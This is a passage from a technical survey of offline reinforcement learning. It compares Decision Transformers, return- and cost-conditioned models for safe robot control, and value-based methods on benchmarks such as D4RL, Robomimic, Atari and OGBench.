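Chen and colleagues ran their models with a wide range of target returns and plotted the return achieved for each target. On every task, higher targets went with higher returns. In Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the achieved returns matched the targets almost perfectly.

Later tests found a weaker link between target and return. When Emmons and colleagues varied the target for their small network on Walker2d's medium-expert data, its returns matched the two skill levels in the data instead of rising steadily with the target. A target of 100 led to a return of about 70, and a target of 110 to about 105. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, tested the Decision Transformer and several of its successors and found large gaps between target and return. In HalfCheetah, changing the target barely changed the return.

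### Making the model attend to the return

Tanaka and colleagues looked for the cause in a Decision Transformer trained on medium-replay data from Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The return-to-go token ends an episode at 0 if the robot meets its target exactly. Whatever the target, the token fell in an almost straight line and finished far below 0, because the robot kept earning rewards at the same pace after reaching the target.

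They attribute this to self-attention. A token's attention weights across the tokens it reads add up to 1, so more weight on states leaves less for returns. In the model's first layer, the state token used to predict the action put most of its weight on states and very little on returns. This is probably because recent states already show how well the robot is running, so the return-to-go adds little to the prediction of the next recorded action.

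The RADT model removes the returns-to-go from the main sequence and supplies them in two other ways. First, each state and action token attends to a separate sequence of only returns-to-go, so all the attention weight goes to returns. Second, the return-to-go at each step rescales that step's state and action tokens through adaptive layer normalisation, as in Decoupled DT.

To measure accuracy, Tanaka and colleagues chose seven evenly spaced targets for each dataset, leaving out the highest and lowest 5% of recorded returns. They rescaled returns so that the lowest target was 0 and the highest 100, then averaged the absolute difference between target and return:

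| Dataset | Decision Transformer | RADT |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium-replay | 23.2 | 3.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 16.3 | 6.5 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 36.9 | 36.3 |
| Breakout | 21.8 | 11.9 |
| Qbert | 184.1 | 40.7 |

RADT reduced the error by 44.6% across twelve simulated-robot datasets and by 65.5% across four Atari games. The Atari figure depends heavily on Qbert, where the Decision Transformer's error varied enormously between training runs. In the other three games, the error fell by about half. The error barely fell on HalfCheetah's medium data, probably because most of its trajectories have similar returns and the model sees few examples of other returns.

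Tanaka and colleagues also tested each change separately on the medium-replay data. On Ant, the step-by-step rescaling alone cut the error by 81%, the separate attention alone by 58%, and the two together by 85%. Training took 28% longer than for a Decision Transformer.

### Making higher targets lead to better actions

RADT gives the model better access to the target but doesn't check what the model does with it. Yang and Zhang's method, Q-ALIGN DT, adds that check to the training loss. Its rule is that raising the target should never lead to an action with a lower value. During training, the program gets one action for the recorded returns-to-go and another after shifting them all by a random amount δ. A value network scores both actions, and the penalty is

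$$L_{\text{align}} = \begin{cases} |Q(s,a_\delta) - Q(s,a)| & \text{if the value moved in the opposite direction to } \delta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose that on the landing, the parcel robot's model picks the ramp (value 10) for a target of 8 and the lift (value 8) for a target of 10. Raising the target lowers the value by 2, so the penalty is 2. If the model swapped its choices, the penalty would be 0.

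The penalty compares values with each other, so it is unaffected if the value network overestimates every action by the same amount. But the correct order doesn't guarantee that returns match their targets. A policy that earned 50, 60 and 70 for targets of 80, 90 and 100 would still satisfy the rule. Q-ALIGN DT relies on the ordinary imitation loss, which it keeps, for that match.

The value network learns by bootstrapping, with a Bellman target that uses the action the policy would choose in the next state if the target return were higher by a fixed amount. Yang and Zhang's analysis shows that with no increase, the network learns values close to those of the behaviour policy. With a large enough increase, its values approach those of the best policy the data support. In HalfCheetah, a larger increase generally improved the highest score but made the policy slightly less accurate at following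 targets.

They measure accuracy by the root mean squared error over $n$ targets:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(\text{achieved score}_j - \text{target score}_j\big)^2}$$

| Model | Average of nine locomotion datasets | HalfCheetah, medium-replay | HalfCheetah, medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 21.4 | 30.9 | 19.8 |
| Q-value regularised Transformer | 34.2 | 28.3 | 21.2 |
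| RADT | 18.6 | 50.2 | 17.6 |
| Q-ALIGN DT | 9.0 | 17.8 | 1.2 |

The Q-value regularised Transformer matches the target poorly on average because its loss pushes actions towards the highest value whatever the target, so it gets high scores but is hard to control. Q-ALIGN DT had the lowest error on seven of the nine datasets, and RADT did better on the other two, both from Hopper. Part of Q-ALIGN DT's advantage comes from an extra convolution layer. Without it, the error on the medium datasets rose from 9.2 to 14.2, while the highest scores barely changed.

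These errors are not comparable with those that Tanaka and colleagues report, because Yang and Zhang used the benchmark's whole range of returns for every dataset, including targets far above anything in the data. Their errors therefore depend both on how well a policy follows its target and on how high a return it can achieve. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay data, the Decision Transformer's usual score is 36.6. If the targets run evenly from 0 to 100, a policy that followed them perfectly up to 36.6 and stayed there for all higher targets would have an error of about 29, while one that earned 36.6 whatever the target would have an error of about 32. The Decision Transformer's error of 30.9 falls between the two, so it is weak evidence of how well the model follows achievable targets. The medium-expert data are a better test because they include expert trajectories, and Q-ALIGN DT's lead on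 them is very large.

RADT's error of 50.2 is too high to fit either pattern, which suggests that its return dropped sharply at targets above the recorded range. In Tanaka and colleagues' test, which used only targets within that range, RADT's error on the same dataset was only 1.8. A model that follows achievable targets closely may therefore be more likely to fail when given impossible ones.

Yang and Zhang also showed a practical use for accurate control. HalfCheetah rewards faster running, so they used the target return to request particular speeds from a model trained on its medium-expert data. On a benchmark that rewards matching a requested speed, where scores closer to zero are better, Q-ALIGN DT scored −142 and a Decision Transformer scored −765. A model trained on the speed task itself scored −39 with a short expert demonstration and −188 without one.

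### Targets beyond the data

Users often ask for a higher return than any recorded trajectory achieved. The formula for the ideal return-conditioned policy is then undefined, because it divides by the probability of the target return, which is zero. The outcome depends on how the network generalises.

Decision Transformers occasionally extrapolate beyond the returns in their training data. In Seaquest, Chen and colleagues' model could exceed the highest return in its training data when given a higher target, but its returns in that game were low, with a benchmark score of only 2.5.

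The policy's performance can also collapse when the target return is too high. Nguyen and colleagues used the small network from Emmons and colleagues and set its target to an expert's return on every dataset. On HalfCheetah, it scored 16.2 when trained on the medium data and −0.4 when trained on the medium-replay data. Emmons and colleagues had reported 41.6 and 38.0 with lower targets tuned to each dataset.

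A network that ignores an unfamiliar return should imitate the operators as ordinary behaviour cloning does, because its only other inputs are states and actions. Nguyen and colleagues found with their merged tokens that the Decision Transformer's stability at high targets depends partly on being able to ignore the return. It doesn't seem to ignore the target completely, though. On Hopper's medium-replay data, it scored 56.4 with an expert target, while Chen and colleagues' behaviour cloning scored 27.6.

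Nguyen and colleagues' remedy, *ConserWeightive Behavioral Cloning*, trains the network to handle requests for returns higher than any in the data. It takes the top 5% of trajectories and adds a random amount to their returns-to-go, enough to raise the total to at least the highest return in the data. The network then learns to predict the original actions from these inflated returns. For example, if the best parcel deliveries earned 8, the network would learn to imitate them when a user asks for 12.

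The method also shows the network more good trajectories during training. It sorts them into 20 groups by return and samples each group with probability

$$P(\text{group}) \;\propto\; \frac{f}{f+\lambda}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{|\bar r - r_{\max}|}{\kappa}\right)$$

Here $f$ is the group's share of the dataset, $\bar r$ is its average return, and $r_{\max}$ is the highest return in the data. The exponential gives more weight to groups with high returns, and a smaller κ strengthens this effect. The fraction gives less weight to very small groups, so that a few exceptional trajectories don't dominate training.

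With an expert's return as the target, the method raised the small network's average on nine locomotion datasets from 64.6 to 76.5. Over 60% of that gain came from the two HalfCheetah datasets where the network had collapsed. Reweighting alone did not prevent the network's collapse at high targets. The Decision Transformer, which had less room for improvement, rose from 66.7 to 71.9 with reweighting.

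### Choosing a target without test runs

Emmons and colleagues tuned the target for every task by running tests in the environment, using 40 for HalfCheetah's medium data, 60 for Hopper's and 110 for all the medium-expert datasets. They describe choosing a target offline as an open problem. Nguyen and colleagues object that such tuning defeats the purpose of offline learning.

A simple alternative is never to ask for more than the highest recorded return. On Walker2d's medium data, however, the small network did better with 80% of the maximum, while the maximum itself was best on the other two Walker2d datasets. This limit also prevents any extrapolation. With ConserWeightive Behavioral Cloning, always asking for the expert's return matched or beat the best of the four targets tried on the plain network in all three datasets, but the user still has to know what an expert would score.

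### Safety as a second signal

A return adds up everything that happened, so a policy can offset a dangerous step with enough reward elsewhere. To prevent this, safety researchers often record a separate *cost* at each step. In the parcel example, every near miss with a person could cost 1. The aim is then to maximise the expected return $R$ while keeping the expected total cost $C$ within a limit κ:

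$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[C] \le \kappa$$

In a *constrained Markov decision process*, the safety limit applies to the average across trips. If the limit is 10 near misses per trip, a robot that had none on nine trips and 100 on the tenth would still comply.

Value-based methods usually handle the limit with a *Lagrange multiplier*, λ, which acts as an adjustable price on cost. The policy maximises return minus λ times cost. After each update, the program compares the estimated cost $\hat C$ with the limit and adjusts the price:

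$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \beta(\hat C - \kappa)\big)$$

The penalty on cost rises when the estimated cost is above the limit and falls when the estimate is below it. The constant β sets the size of the adjustment.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this is fragile offline. If a value network overestimates every policy's return by 3, the best policy stays the same. But a uniform error in the cost estimate matters, because the method compares that estimate with a fixed limit. If the limit is 10 and the true cost is 12 but the estimate is 9, the penalty weight falls when it should rise. Overestimating the cost makes the policy too cautious. The limit must also stay fixed during training, so each new limit needs a new policy.

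### The Constrained Decision Transformer

Liu and colleagues add a fourth kind of token, the *cost-to-go*, which is the sum of costs from the present step to the end of the episode. The user sets one target for return and one for cost, and the program subtracts each reward and cost from its target as it arrives. To change the safety limit, the user only has to change the starting cost target.

The two targets may be incompatible. Suppose deliveries by the ramp earn 8 but involve 5 near misses, while those by the lift earn 6 with 1 near miss. No recorded trip meets a request for a return of 8 with at most 2 near misses. The model might take the lift and fall short of the return, or take the ramp and exceed the limit.

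The remedy is to add examples in which safety takes priority. The program picks a random cost limit and a return higher than any trajectory with that cost achieved. It then finds the highest-return trajectory within the limit and adds a copy to the dataset, relabelled with this impossible request. Here it would copy the lift delivery, raising its returns-to-go by 2 and its costs-to-go by 1, so that they start at 8 and 2. The model then learns to take the lift when given that request.

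A lucky trajectory with a high return and low cost could distort this step, because the program would copy it many times. Liu and colleagues therefore filter out isolated outliers and sample from several trajectories near the best safe one. Their model also predicts a probability distribution over actions instead of a single action, and the loss includes a small bonus for keeping that distribution broad.

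They tested the method on five tasks in which simulated cars, drones and ants run or circle within boundaries. A step in violation costs 1, and the default limit is 10 per episode. The table divides the cost by the limit, so a value above 1 is a violation:

| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained Decision Transformer | 83.0 | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
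| the same without relabelling | 85.0 | 1.54 | 0 of 5 |
| Decision Transformer with a cost token | 86.4 | 4.42 | 0 of 5 |
| Cloning of safe trajectories | 71.0 | 0.39 | 5 of 5 |
| CPQ | 75.9 | 2.84 | 3 of 5 |
| COptiDICE | 50.7 | 2.96 | 2 of 5 |
| BCQ with a Lagrange multiplier | 79.5 | 2.67 | 0 of 5 |

CPQ is a value-based method that makes both reward and cost estimates conservative. COptiDICE reweights the recorded steps to maximise return under a bound on expected cost. Neither was reliable. CPQ had almost no violations in three tasks, but its cost was nearly ten times the limit in one of the drone tasks.

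Adding only the cost token also failed. In the task where a car runs between two boundaries, that version had about 118 steps in violation per episode. When Liu and colleagues held the cost target fixed and raised the return target, the cost of the version without relabelling rose until it broke the limit, while the full model stayed within it. A single trained model also followed a range of cost targets, and its cost levelled off when the target exceeded anything in the data.

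The datasets suited this approach. Liu and colleagues collected them with a safe-learning algorithm while gradually raising its cost limit, then thinned the trajectories to cover the combinations of cost and return more evenly. Real logs are unlikely to cover them as well. Cloning only the safe trajectories also met every limit, with a lower average cost, so the main benefits of the Constrained Decision Transformer over this simple method were higher reward and an adjustable limit.

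A problem is also harder when safety and reward conflict in the data. If the best safe trajectory has a higher return than any unsafe one, a policy trained only to get a high return is likely to be safe. Liu and colleagues tested this by deleting high-reward trajectories that broke the safety limit. Ordinary methods, including a Decision Transformer without cost tokens, then became much safer.

### The DSRL benchmark and newer methods

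*Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents a larger collection, DSRL, as the safety counterpart to D4RL. DSRL has 38 datasets from three simulators, according to *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024). One simulator, BulletSafetyGym, also supplied the environments for Liu and colleagues' five tasks. The others are SafetyGymnasium, where robots avoid hazards on the way to a goal, and the driving simulator MetaDrive. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the standard test, which uses three cost limits and three training runs per dataset. The limits are 20, 40 and 80 in SafetyGymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 in the other two simulators.

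Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, report that models conditioned on cost often violated their limits, both in earlier work and in their own experiments. Their method, RCDT, keeps the two targets and adds three terms to the training loss. One gives each trajectory a weight of

$$W = e^{\alpha R}\;\sigma\big(\gamma\,(c_{\text{lim}} - C)\big)$$

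where σ is a smooth step from 0 to 1. A trajectory at the reference cost $c_{\text{lim}}$ gets half the weight it would have at a much lower cost, and a trajectory far above it gets almost none. The other two terms reward actions with high estimated returns and penalise those with high estimated costs. A Lagrange multiplier sets the strength of the cost penalty.

Bai and colleagues report better combinations of return and cost on DSRL than earlier methods, using one trained policy for all the limits. But RCDT learns its cost estimates by bootstrapping, which may reintroduce the bias that Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead changes how the model receives the cost information, with the aim of keeping costs within the limit.

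FISOR, a value-based method, replaces the limit on average cost with the stricter aim of no violations. As Bai and colleagues describe it, FISOR looks for the largest region of states in which the data show that a policy can avoid violations altogether. Inside that region the policy seeks reward, and outside it the policy tries to reduce the danger. FISOR then trains a diffusion model by weighted behaviour cloning. Its scores therefore measure success at a different task from those of a cost-conditioned model, which is allowed to incur cost up to a set limit.

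### Why a cost target does not enforce a limit

A safety limit is a maximum, so any lower cost is acceptable, but training on recorded actions trains the model to match the limit exactly. It learns which actions preceded a cost of 10, just as it learns which preceded a return of 80. With unlimited data, a policy given a cost target of 10 would imitate trajectories that cost exactly 10, even if others earned the same return at a cost of 2.

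Bai and colleagues extend Brandfonbrener and colleagues' theorem to this setting. The bound on the gap between the targets and the average results has essentially the same form, but joint coverage, the probability that the behaviour policy achieves both targets in the same episode, replaces return coverage. If a tenth of the trips achieve the return target and a tenth achieve the cost target, one in a hundred achieves both when the two are independent, and fewer do when safe trips tend to earn less, as in the parcel example. The bound is therefore weakest for high return at low cost, which is usually what the user wants.

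The inequality that Bai and colleagues state limits how far the cost can fall below its target, but a safety guarantee has to limit how far the cost can rise above it. The same reasoning should work in that direction, because the cost of each step has a maximum. The guarantee would still cover only the average cost of an ideal model, so single episodes could exceed the target.

Nothing in the execution loop blocks an action that would exceed the limit. If the parcel robot has a remaining budget of 1 and then has two near misses, the cost-to-go token becomes −1. Costs are never negative, so no training example had a negative cost-to-go, and the model has never learned what to do once it has exceeded the limit. RCDT's penalty shapes the policy during training but doesn't block actions during execution, and Bai and colleagues describe its cost level as a reference, not a hard constraint.

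### Constraints on each plan

A trajectory planner predicts states before the robot moves, so a program can check and correct them. Adding a penalty to Diffuser's return network only makes unsafe plans less likely. SafeDiffuser (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) goes further by changing every denoising step.

The engineer first writes a *barrier function* $b(x)$ that is positive or zero when a planned state $x$ is safe and negative when it isn't. To keep the parcel robot out of a circular area with centre $c$ and radius 2 metres, the function could be $b(x) = \lVert x-c\rVert^2 - 4$. If the diffusion model would move a planned state in direction $u_0$, the program uses the closest direction $u$ that satisfies a safety condition, which in simplified form is

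$$\min_u\;\lVert u-u_0\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla b(x)\cdot u + k\,b(x)\ge 0$$

The constant $k$ is positive. Three metres from the centre, $b$ is 5, and denoising can move the point closer as long as $b$ does not fall too fast. At the edge, $b$ is 0 and must not fall. One metre from the centre, $b$ is −3, so the correction must push the point outwards. Xiao and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings, the finished plan satisfies the constraint.

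The correction can damage the plan by trapping some points on one side of the obstacle and the rest on the other, leaving a jump that no robot could follow. Xiao and colleagues reduce this problem with versions that relax the constraint in the early rounds, when the plan is still mostly noise.

The proof also guarantees only that the plan satisfies the formula the engineer wrote. If the robot's map is wrong, or someone moves a table into the corridor, a plan that satisfies the formula can still cause a collision. The robot also has to follow the plan closely, including between the planned points, which depends on a learned model or a controller that the proof does not cover. These conditions may be reasonable for a fixed obstacle and a well-understood robot.

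Safety limits are harder to meet when nobody can write the constraint as a formula. An engineer can easily describe a closed area, but not what startles a visitor. Someone reviewing the log could assign a cost to each moment when a visitor was startled, and a Constrained Decision Transformer could learn from those labels.

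## How the two families compare on benchmarks

Most benchmarks measure only the return a method achieves. By that measure, the ranking of Decision Transformers and value-based methods has changed several times since 2021, often because researchers reran an old baseline or added a simple one that earlier papers had left out.

### The original tests

Chen and colleagues compared the Decision Transformer mainly with CQL. It averaged 74.7 on nine D4RL locomotion datasets, and CQL averaged 63.9. However, they copied CQL's scores from results on an older version of D4RL, where scores are lower. The Decision Transformer's lead comes entirely from three datasets: Hopper medium-replay, Walker2d medium-replay and HalfCheetah medium-expert. On the other six, the two methods averaged almost the same.

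On Atari, neither the Decision Transformer nor CQL was clearly better when both trained on 1% of DQN's recorded experience. The Decision Transformer scored higher in Breakout (267.5 to 211.1) and slightly higher in Seaquest. CQL was slightly ahead in Pong and far ahead in Qbert (104.2 to 15.4).

The Decision Transformer's clearest win came in Key-to-Door, where the reward in the last room depends on a key in the first. All the training data came from random actions:

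| Training data | Decision Transformer | Filtered cloning | CQL | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 trajectories | 71.8% | 69.9% | 13.1% | 1.4% |
| 10,000 trajectories | 94.6% | 95.1% | 13.3% | 1.6% |

CQL has to pass the value of the key back through every step in the empty middle room. The return-to-go labels the step where the agent picks up the key with the final result, which links the two directly. Filtered cloning did just as well by copying only the successful episodes. Random actions succeed about 3% of the time, so filtered cloning probably had only about 30 trajectories to copy in the smaller dataset.

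Chen and colleagues also altered three Hopper datasets so that the whole return arrived at the last step. The Decision Transformer lost between 0.3 and 6.9 points, while CQL's scores fell from 48.6–111.0 to 2.0–9.0. This test puts CQL at an extra disadvantage because the last reward now depends on the whole episode, and CQL's networks can't predict it accurately from the current state alone. A Decision Transformer receives the return as an input, so it doesn't have to predict it.

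### Rerunning CQL

Bhargava and colleagues ran all the methods themselves, with five training runs for each. They used the same locomotion datasets from D4RL, and two Robomimic tasks (lifting a cube and moving a can) with data from partly trained agents:

| Benchmark | Rewards | Decision Transformer | CQL | Cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL | at every step | 77.5 | 83.6 | 38.7 |
| D4RL | at the end only | 76.6 | 40.8 | 38.7 |
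| Robomimic | at every step | 89.6 | 35.2 | 57.2 |
| Robomimic | at the end only | 88.2 | 30.0 | 57.2 |

CQL scored higher than the Decision Transformer on D4RL with the original rewards. Moving the rewards to the end of each trajectory halved CQL's score but left the Decision Transformer's almost unchanged.

On Robomimic, CQL moved the can successfully in only 2% of attempts, even with rewards at every step, while behaviour cloning succeeded in 55% on the same data. CQL's training probably failed, since it did so much worse than simple copying. The result is therefore better evidence that CQL is unreliable than that value-based methods in general can't do the task.

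Cloning did best when the demonstrations came from people. With data from one skilled operator, success rates on three Robomimic tasks averaged 91.3% for cloning, 83.1% for the Decision Transformer and 45.6% for CQL. With data from the least skilled operators, the averages were 59.5%, 52.4% and 5.8%. Bhargava and colleagues suspect that these datasets were good enough to copy but too small for a transformer.

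In an experiment that trained both methods on different amounts of D4RL data, starting with the highest-return trajectories, CQL reached its highest score with about 5% of the data, while the Decision Transformer needed about 20%. Adding worse trajectories sometimes lowered CQL's score but never the Decision Transformer's, probably because the return labels distinguish good trajectories from bad ones.

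Adding an equal amount of random behaviour to the data reduced both methods' performance by less than 10% on average, but CQL's results were erratic. On the skilled operator's data, its success rate fell almost to zero for lifting the cube and nearly doubled for moving the can.

On the shortest Robomimic task, behaviour cloning, CQL and the Decision Transformer all succeeded almost every time when trained on a skilled operator's data. As the tasks got longer, CQL declined most and cloning least. The Decision Transformer did best when random behaviour was added to the data.

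Bhargava and colleagues tested how well policies recover from disturbances by adding random noise to their actions at test time. With moderate noise and medium-expert data, all three methods lost a similar share of their scores. With stronger noise and medium-replay data, CQL lost the least. Because the noise was absent from the training data, it added no lucky trajectories to them, so the experiment doesn't test whether a method wrongly credits actions for lucky outcomes.

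### Filtered cloning as a baseline

Chen and colleagues had already found that filtered behaviour cloning performed about as well as the Decision Transformer on simulated robots. On eight datasets from four robots, copying the top 10% of the data averaged 56.7. They give the Decision Transformer's average as 56.1, although its eight listed scores average 54.9. Filtering worked badly in Atari, however. In Pong, it scored 2.5, compared with 106.1 for the Decision Transformer. The full dataset had only 500,000 steps, so a tenth of it was probably too little to learn from.

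Bhargava and colleagues left this baseline out. Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, added it to the tests with rewards at the end, using a small two-layer network. They also trained a Decision Transformer on the filtered data:

| Benchmark | Decision Transformer | Same, filtered data | Filtered cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
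| D4RL | 75.4 | 72.9 | 78.2 |
| Robomimic | 86 | 91 | 89 |

Filtered cloning scored higher than the Decision Transformer on seven of the nine D4RL datasets, but most of its average lead comes from Hopper's medium-replay data, where it scored 93.5 and the Decision Transformer scored 71.6. Without that dataset, the lead shrinks from 2.8 points to 0.4. The Robomimic differences are about as large as the variation between runs. A cautious reading is that the two methods perform about equally well. Even then, filtered cloning is preferable because its network has half as many parameters and trains about three times faster.

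Omori and colleagues explain why Decision Transformers and filtered cloning should get similar results. If the only reward is a 1 for success or a 0 for failure at the end of an episode, every step of a successful trajectory has a return-to-go of 1 and every step of a failed one has 0. Asking for a return of 1 therefore makes the model imitate the successful trajectories, and filtered cloning does the same by deleting the others. If the state is complete, both methods have the same ideal policy. A Decision Transformer could still learn something useful from the failures, such as how the robot moves, but the evidence is mixed, since filtering the data lowered the Decision Transformer's average score on D4RL and raised it on Robomimic.

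The argument is limited because every task described the state as a short list of numbers, with no images to process and little need for history. Filtered cloning also depends on the filter. On Hopper's medium-replay data, Chen and colleagues' score fell from 70.6 to 31.0 when they copied the top 40% instead of the top 10%. Omori and colleagues also suggest that Decision Transformers are rarely preferable when rewards arrive at every step, but they base this on earlier papers rather than new tests.

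### A comparison with IQL

Caunhye and Jeewa (2025), in *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, included IQL in tests on four datasets from Ant, the simulated four-legged robot. For the sparse version, they gave the top quarter of trajectories in each dataset a return of 1 and the rest 0. The average scores were:

| Rewards | Decision Transformer | CQL | IQL |
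|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | 97.2 | 105.4 | 110.6 |
| 1 for the top quarter, 0 for the rest | 98.5 | 96.9 | 83.3 |

The ranking reversed when the rewards became sparse, as it had in Bhargava and colleagues' D4RL tests. On the medium-expert data, the Decision Transformer scored 120.6 with the sparse labels and 90.2 with the original rewards. Half of that dataset comes from an expert, so the top quarter should consist almost entirely of expert trajectories. Requesting a return of 1 then filters for those trajectories, which fits Omori and colleagues' explanation.

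### Training on many games at once

Supporters of sequence models hoped that they would improve with size as language models do. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained one model on 41 Atari games, with 4.1 billion recorded steps from DQN agents at every stage of learning. At each step, the model samples its own target return $R$ instead of using one set by the user:

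$$P(R)\;\propto\;P_{\text{model}}(R)\,\exp\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{R-R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}}-R_{\text{low}}}\right)$$

The first factor is the probability the model assigns to the return, given the current situation, and the second favours high returns. With κ = 10, the second factor is about 150 times as large for a return at the top of the range as for one halfway up. Chen and colleagues used a similar method in their shortest-path puzzle but left it out of the standard Decision Transformer.

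The largest model, with 200 million parameters, reached 126% of human performance, compared with 101% for its training data, with both figures averaged over the middle half of the games. Models trained on a single game still did better. The transformer's performance rose steadily as it grew from 10 million parameters, but CQL did not improve with size. Lee and colleagues also found that a Decision Transformer trained on all the data did better than either a Decision Transformer or a behaviour-cloning model trained on only the top 10%. This is the strongest evidence that return conditioning can make good use of poor trajectories, and it comes from the kind of large, image-based task that Omori and colleagues did not test.

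Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes*, traced CQL's poor scaling to its image network. They point out that return-conditioned models built on the same network had also got worse as they grew. Their version of CQL, called scaled Q-learning, makes three changes:

1. It uses a ResNet, a standard network for image recognition.
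2. It predicts a probability for each possible range of returns and trains with cross-entropy, instead of predicting one number and training with squared error.
3. It rescales the network's internal features to a fixed length, which stabilises training.

The second change raised the median score of one large network from 59.5% to 98.9% of human performance. Pessimism was still essential. On 40 games, the method compared with Lee and colleagues' model as follows, in percentages of human performance:

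| Training data | Average in the data | Multi-Game Decision Transformer | Scaled Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fifth of DQN's experience | 51.0 | 30.6 | 77.8 |
| All of DQN's experience | 93.5 | 111.8 | 114.1 |

Scaled Q-learning used 80 million parameters and the Decision Transformer 200 million. Both groups trained each large model only once, so the small difference on the full data means little. The gap on the weaker data is much larger. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues expected value learning to do well there because of stitching. Stitching can't be the whole explanation, because the Decision Transformer scored well below the average of its training data, and a model that imitates the data well should at least match that average.

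Bhargava and colleagues' results suggest that making a Decision Transformer larger helps only when there is enough data. They trained the models on small datasets from four Atari games. Using five times as much data multiplied the average score by 2.5, but adding layers without more data didn't help.

### From good values to good actions

An accurate value function is useful only if the policy acts on it. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) combined different ways of learning values with three ways of turning them into a policy, and varied the amount of data for each stage separately. Across more than 15,000 training runs, the method of training the policy often mattered more than the method of learning the values.

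Park and colleagues compared IQL's usual weighted behaviour cloning with an objective close to TD3+BC's. The second approach matched or beat the first in 15 of 16 settings. It raised the score from 99 to 191 when used with IQL's values and exploratory data from a simulated walker.

Weighted cloning can only blend recorded actions, so it can't move slightly beyond them even when the learned values indicate that this would help. It also concentrates training on a few examples. An action with a weight of $e^{10}$ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with a weight of $e^{2}$, so the policy can memorise a small part of the data. Comparisons between Decision Transformers and standard IQL may therefore understate what IQL's value function makes possible. However, Park and colleagues tuned the policy objective separately for each setting, which a user with no access to the environment couldn't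 do.

Park and colleagues also found that many policies fail because they reach unfamiliar states. They let IQL continue training in the environment on six tasks and measured how far its actions were from those of a near-optimal expert. In many tasks, this error hardly changed on recorded states but fell on the states the policy actually visited, and the policy's score rose. Data that covered more states often helped more than data of higher quality. They did not test Decision Transformers.

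### Very long tasks

Errors from bootstrapping can build up more in longer tasks. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested whether more data would solve this. They generated up to a billion steps for each of four hard OGBench tasks, about 1,000 times the usual amount. In the hardest task, a robot arm had to move eight cubes into place.

IQL, two other value-based methods and a form of behaviour cloning all stopped improving while still well below full success on most tasks, and all four failed completely on the task with eight cubes. Enlarging one of the value networks 35-fold, to 591 million parameters, did not solve the problem.

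Park and colleagues isolated the cause with a simulated combination lock. The lock has up to 4,096 states in a row, each with one correct action out of two, and a wrong action sends the agent back to the start. They compared ordinary Q-learning with a version that adds up the rewards from $n$ steps before it uses its own estimate:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow r_t+r_{t+1}+\cdots+r_{t+n-1}+\max_{a}Q(s_{t+n},a)$$

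With $n=64$, a value propagates through the whole lock in 64 updates instead of 4,096. Both versions matched their training targets about equally well, but the one-step version's values were much further from the correct ones, and the error grew with distance from the goal. The longer updates also improved results on many of the robot tasks.

This finding might seem to favour Decision Transformers, which don't bootstrap at all. But the cloning method doesn't bootstrap either, and it also stopped improving. Park and colleagues' explanation is that the best action for a distant goal depends on the state in a complicated way, which is hard for any single policy to learn. Dividing the job between two models helped. Their method, SHARSA, works in three steps:

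1. A model of the data proposes several states that the robot could reach $n$ steps later.
2. A value function picks the best of them.
3. A second model predicts the action that leads there.

SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks. SHARSA resembles a trajectory planner that plans a single future state, but it learns its values by bootstrapping over $n$ steps at a time. The main experiments did not include a Decision Transformer or a trajectory planner.

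*Three Steps at a Time* (2026) shortens the problem in another way, by predicting short sequences of actions together. It reports that this improved a value-based method for reaching goals by an average of 32% across 21 OGBench environments. However, *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that shortening the horizon can remove information that a method needs to identify the best policy.

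### The leading methods in 2026

By 2024, the best methods had nearly reached the ceiling on D4RL, according to *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026), and many researchers have since moved to OGBench. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark with 85 datasets and no rewards, but researchers now often use a version with rewards. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) describes the usual set-up, which has ten environments with five tasks each, and every task has a fixed goal and its own reward labels.

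The leading methods on this version are value-based, and many use *flow models*. Like a diffusion model, a flow model turns random noise into a realistic sample, which here is an action or a possible return. Three papers from 2026 illustrate the progress:

- *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers 55 tasks. On four tasks in a large ant maze, its method averaged 91.8% success, compared with 53.3% for IQL and 10.8% for behaviour cloning.
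- *Retimed Bellman Flows* (2026) covers 38 tasks from OGBench and D4RL. On four tasks where a robot arm moves two cubes, its method averaged 74% and IQL 7%.
- *Generative Value Classifier* (2026) reports an average of 67.1% on six tasks after offline training. A further million steps of practice in the environment raised this to 98.9%.

These comparisons show that newer value-based methods far outperform IQL, which was already competitive with Decision Transformers. None of the comparisons includes a Decision Transformer or a trajectory planner, so they don't measure how well a current sequence model would do on the same tasks.

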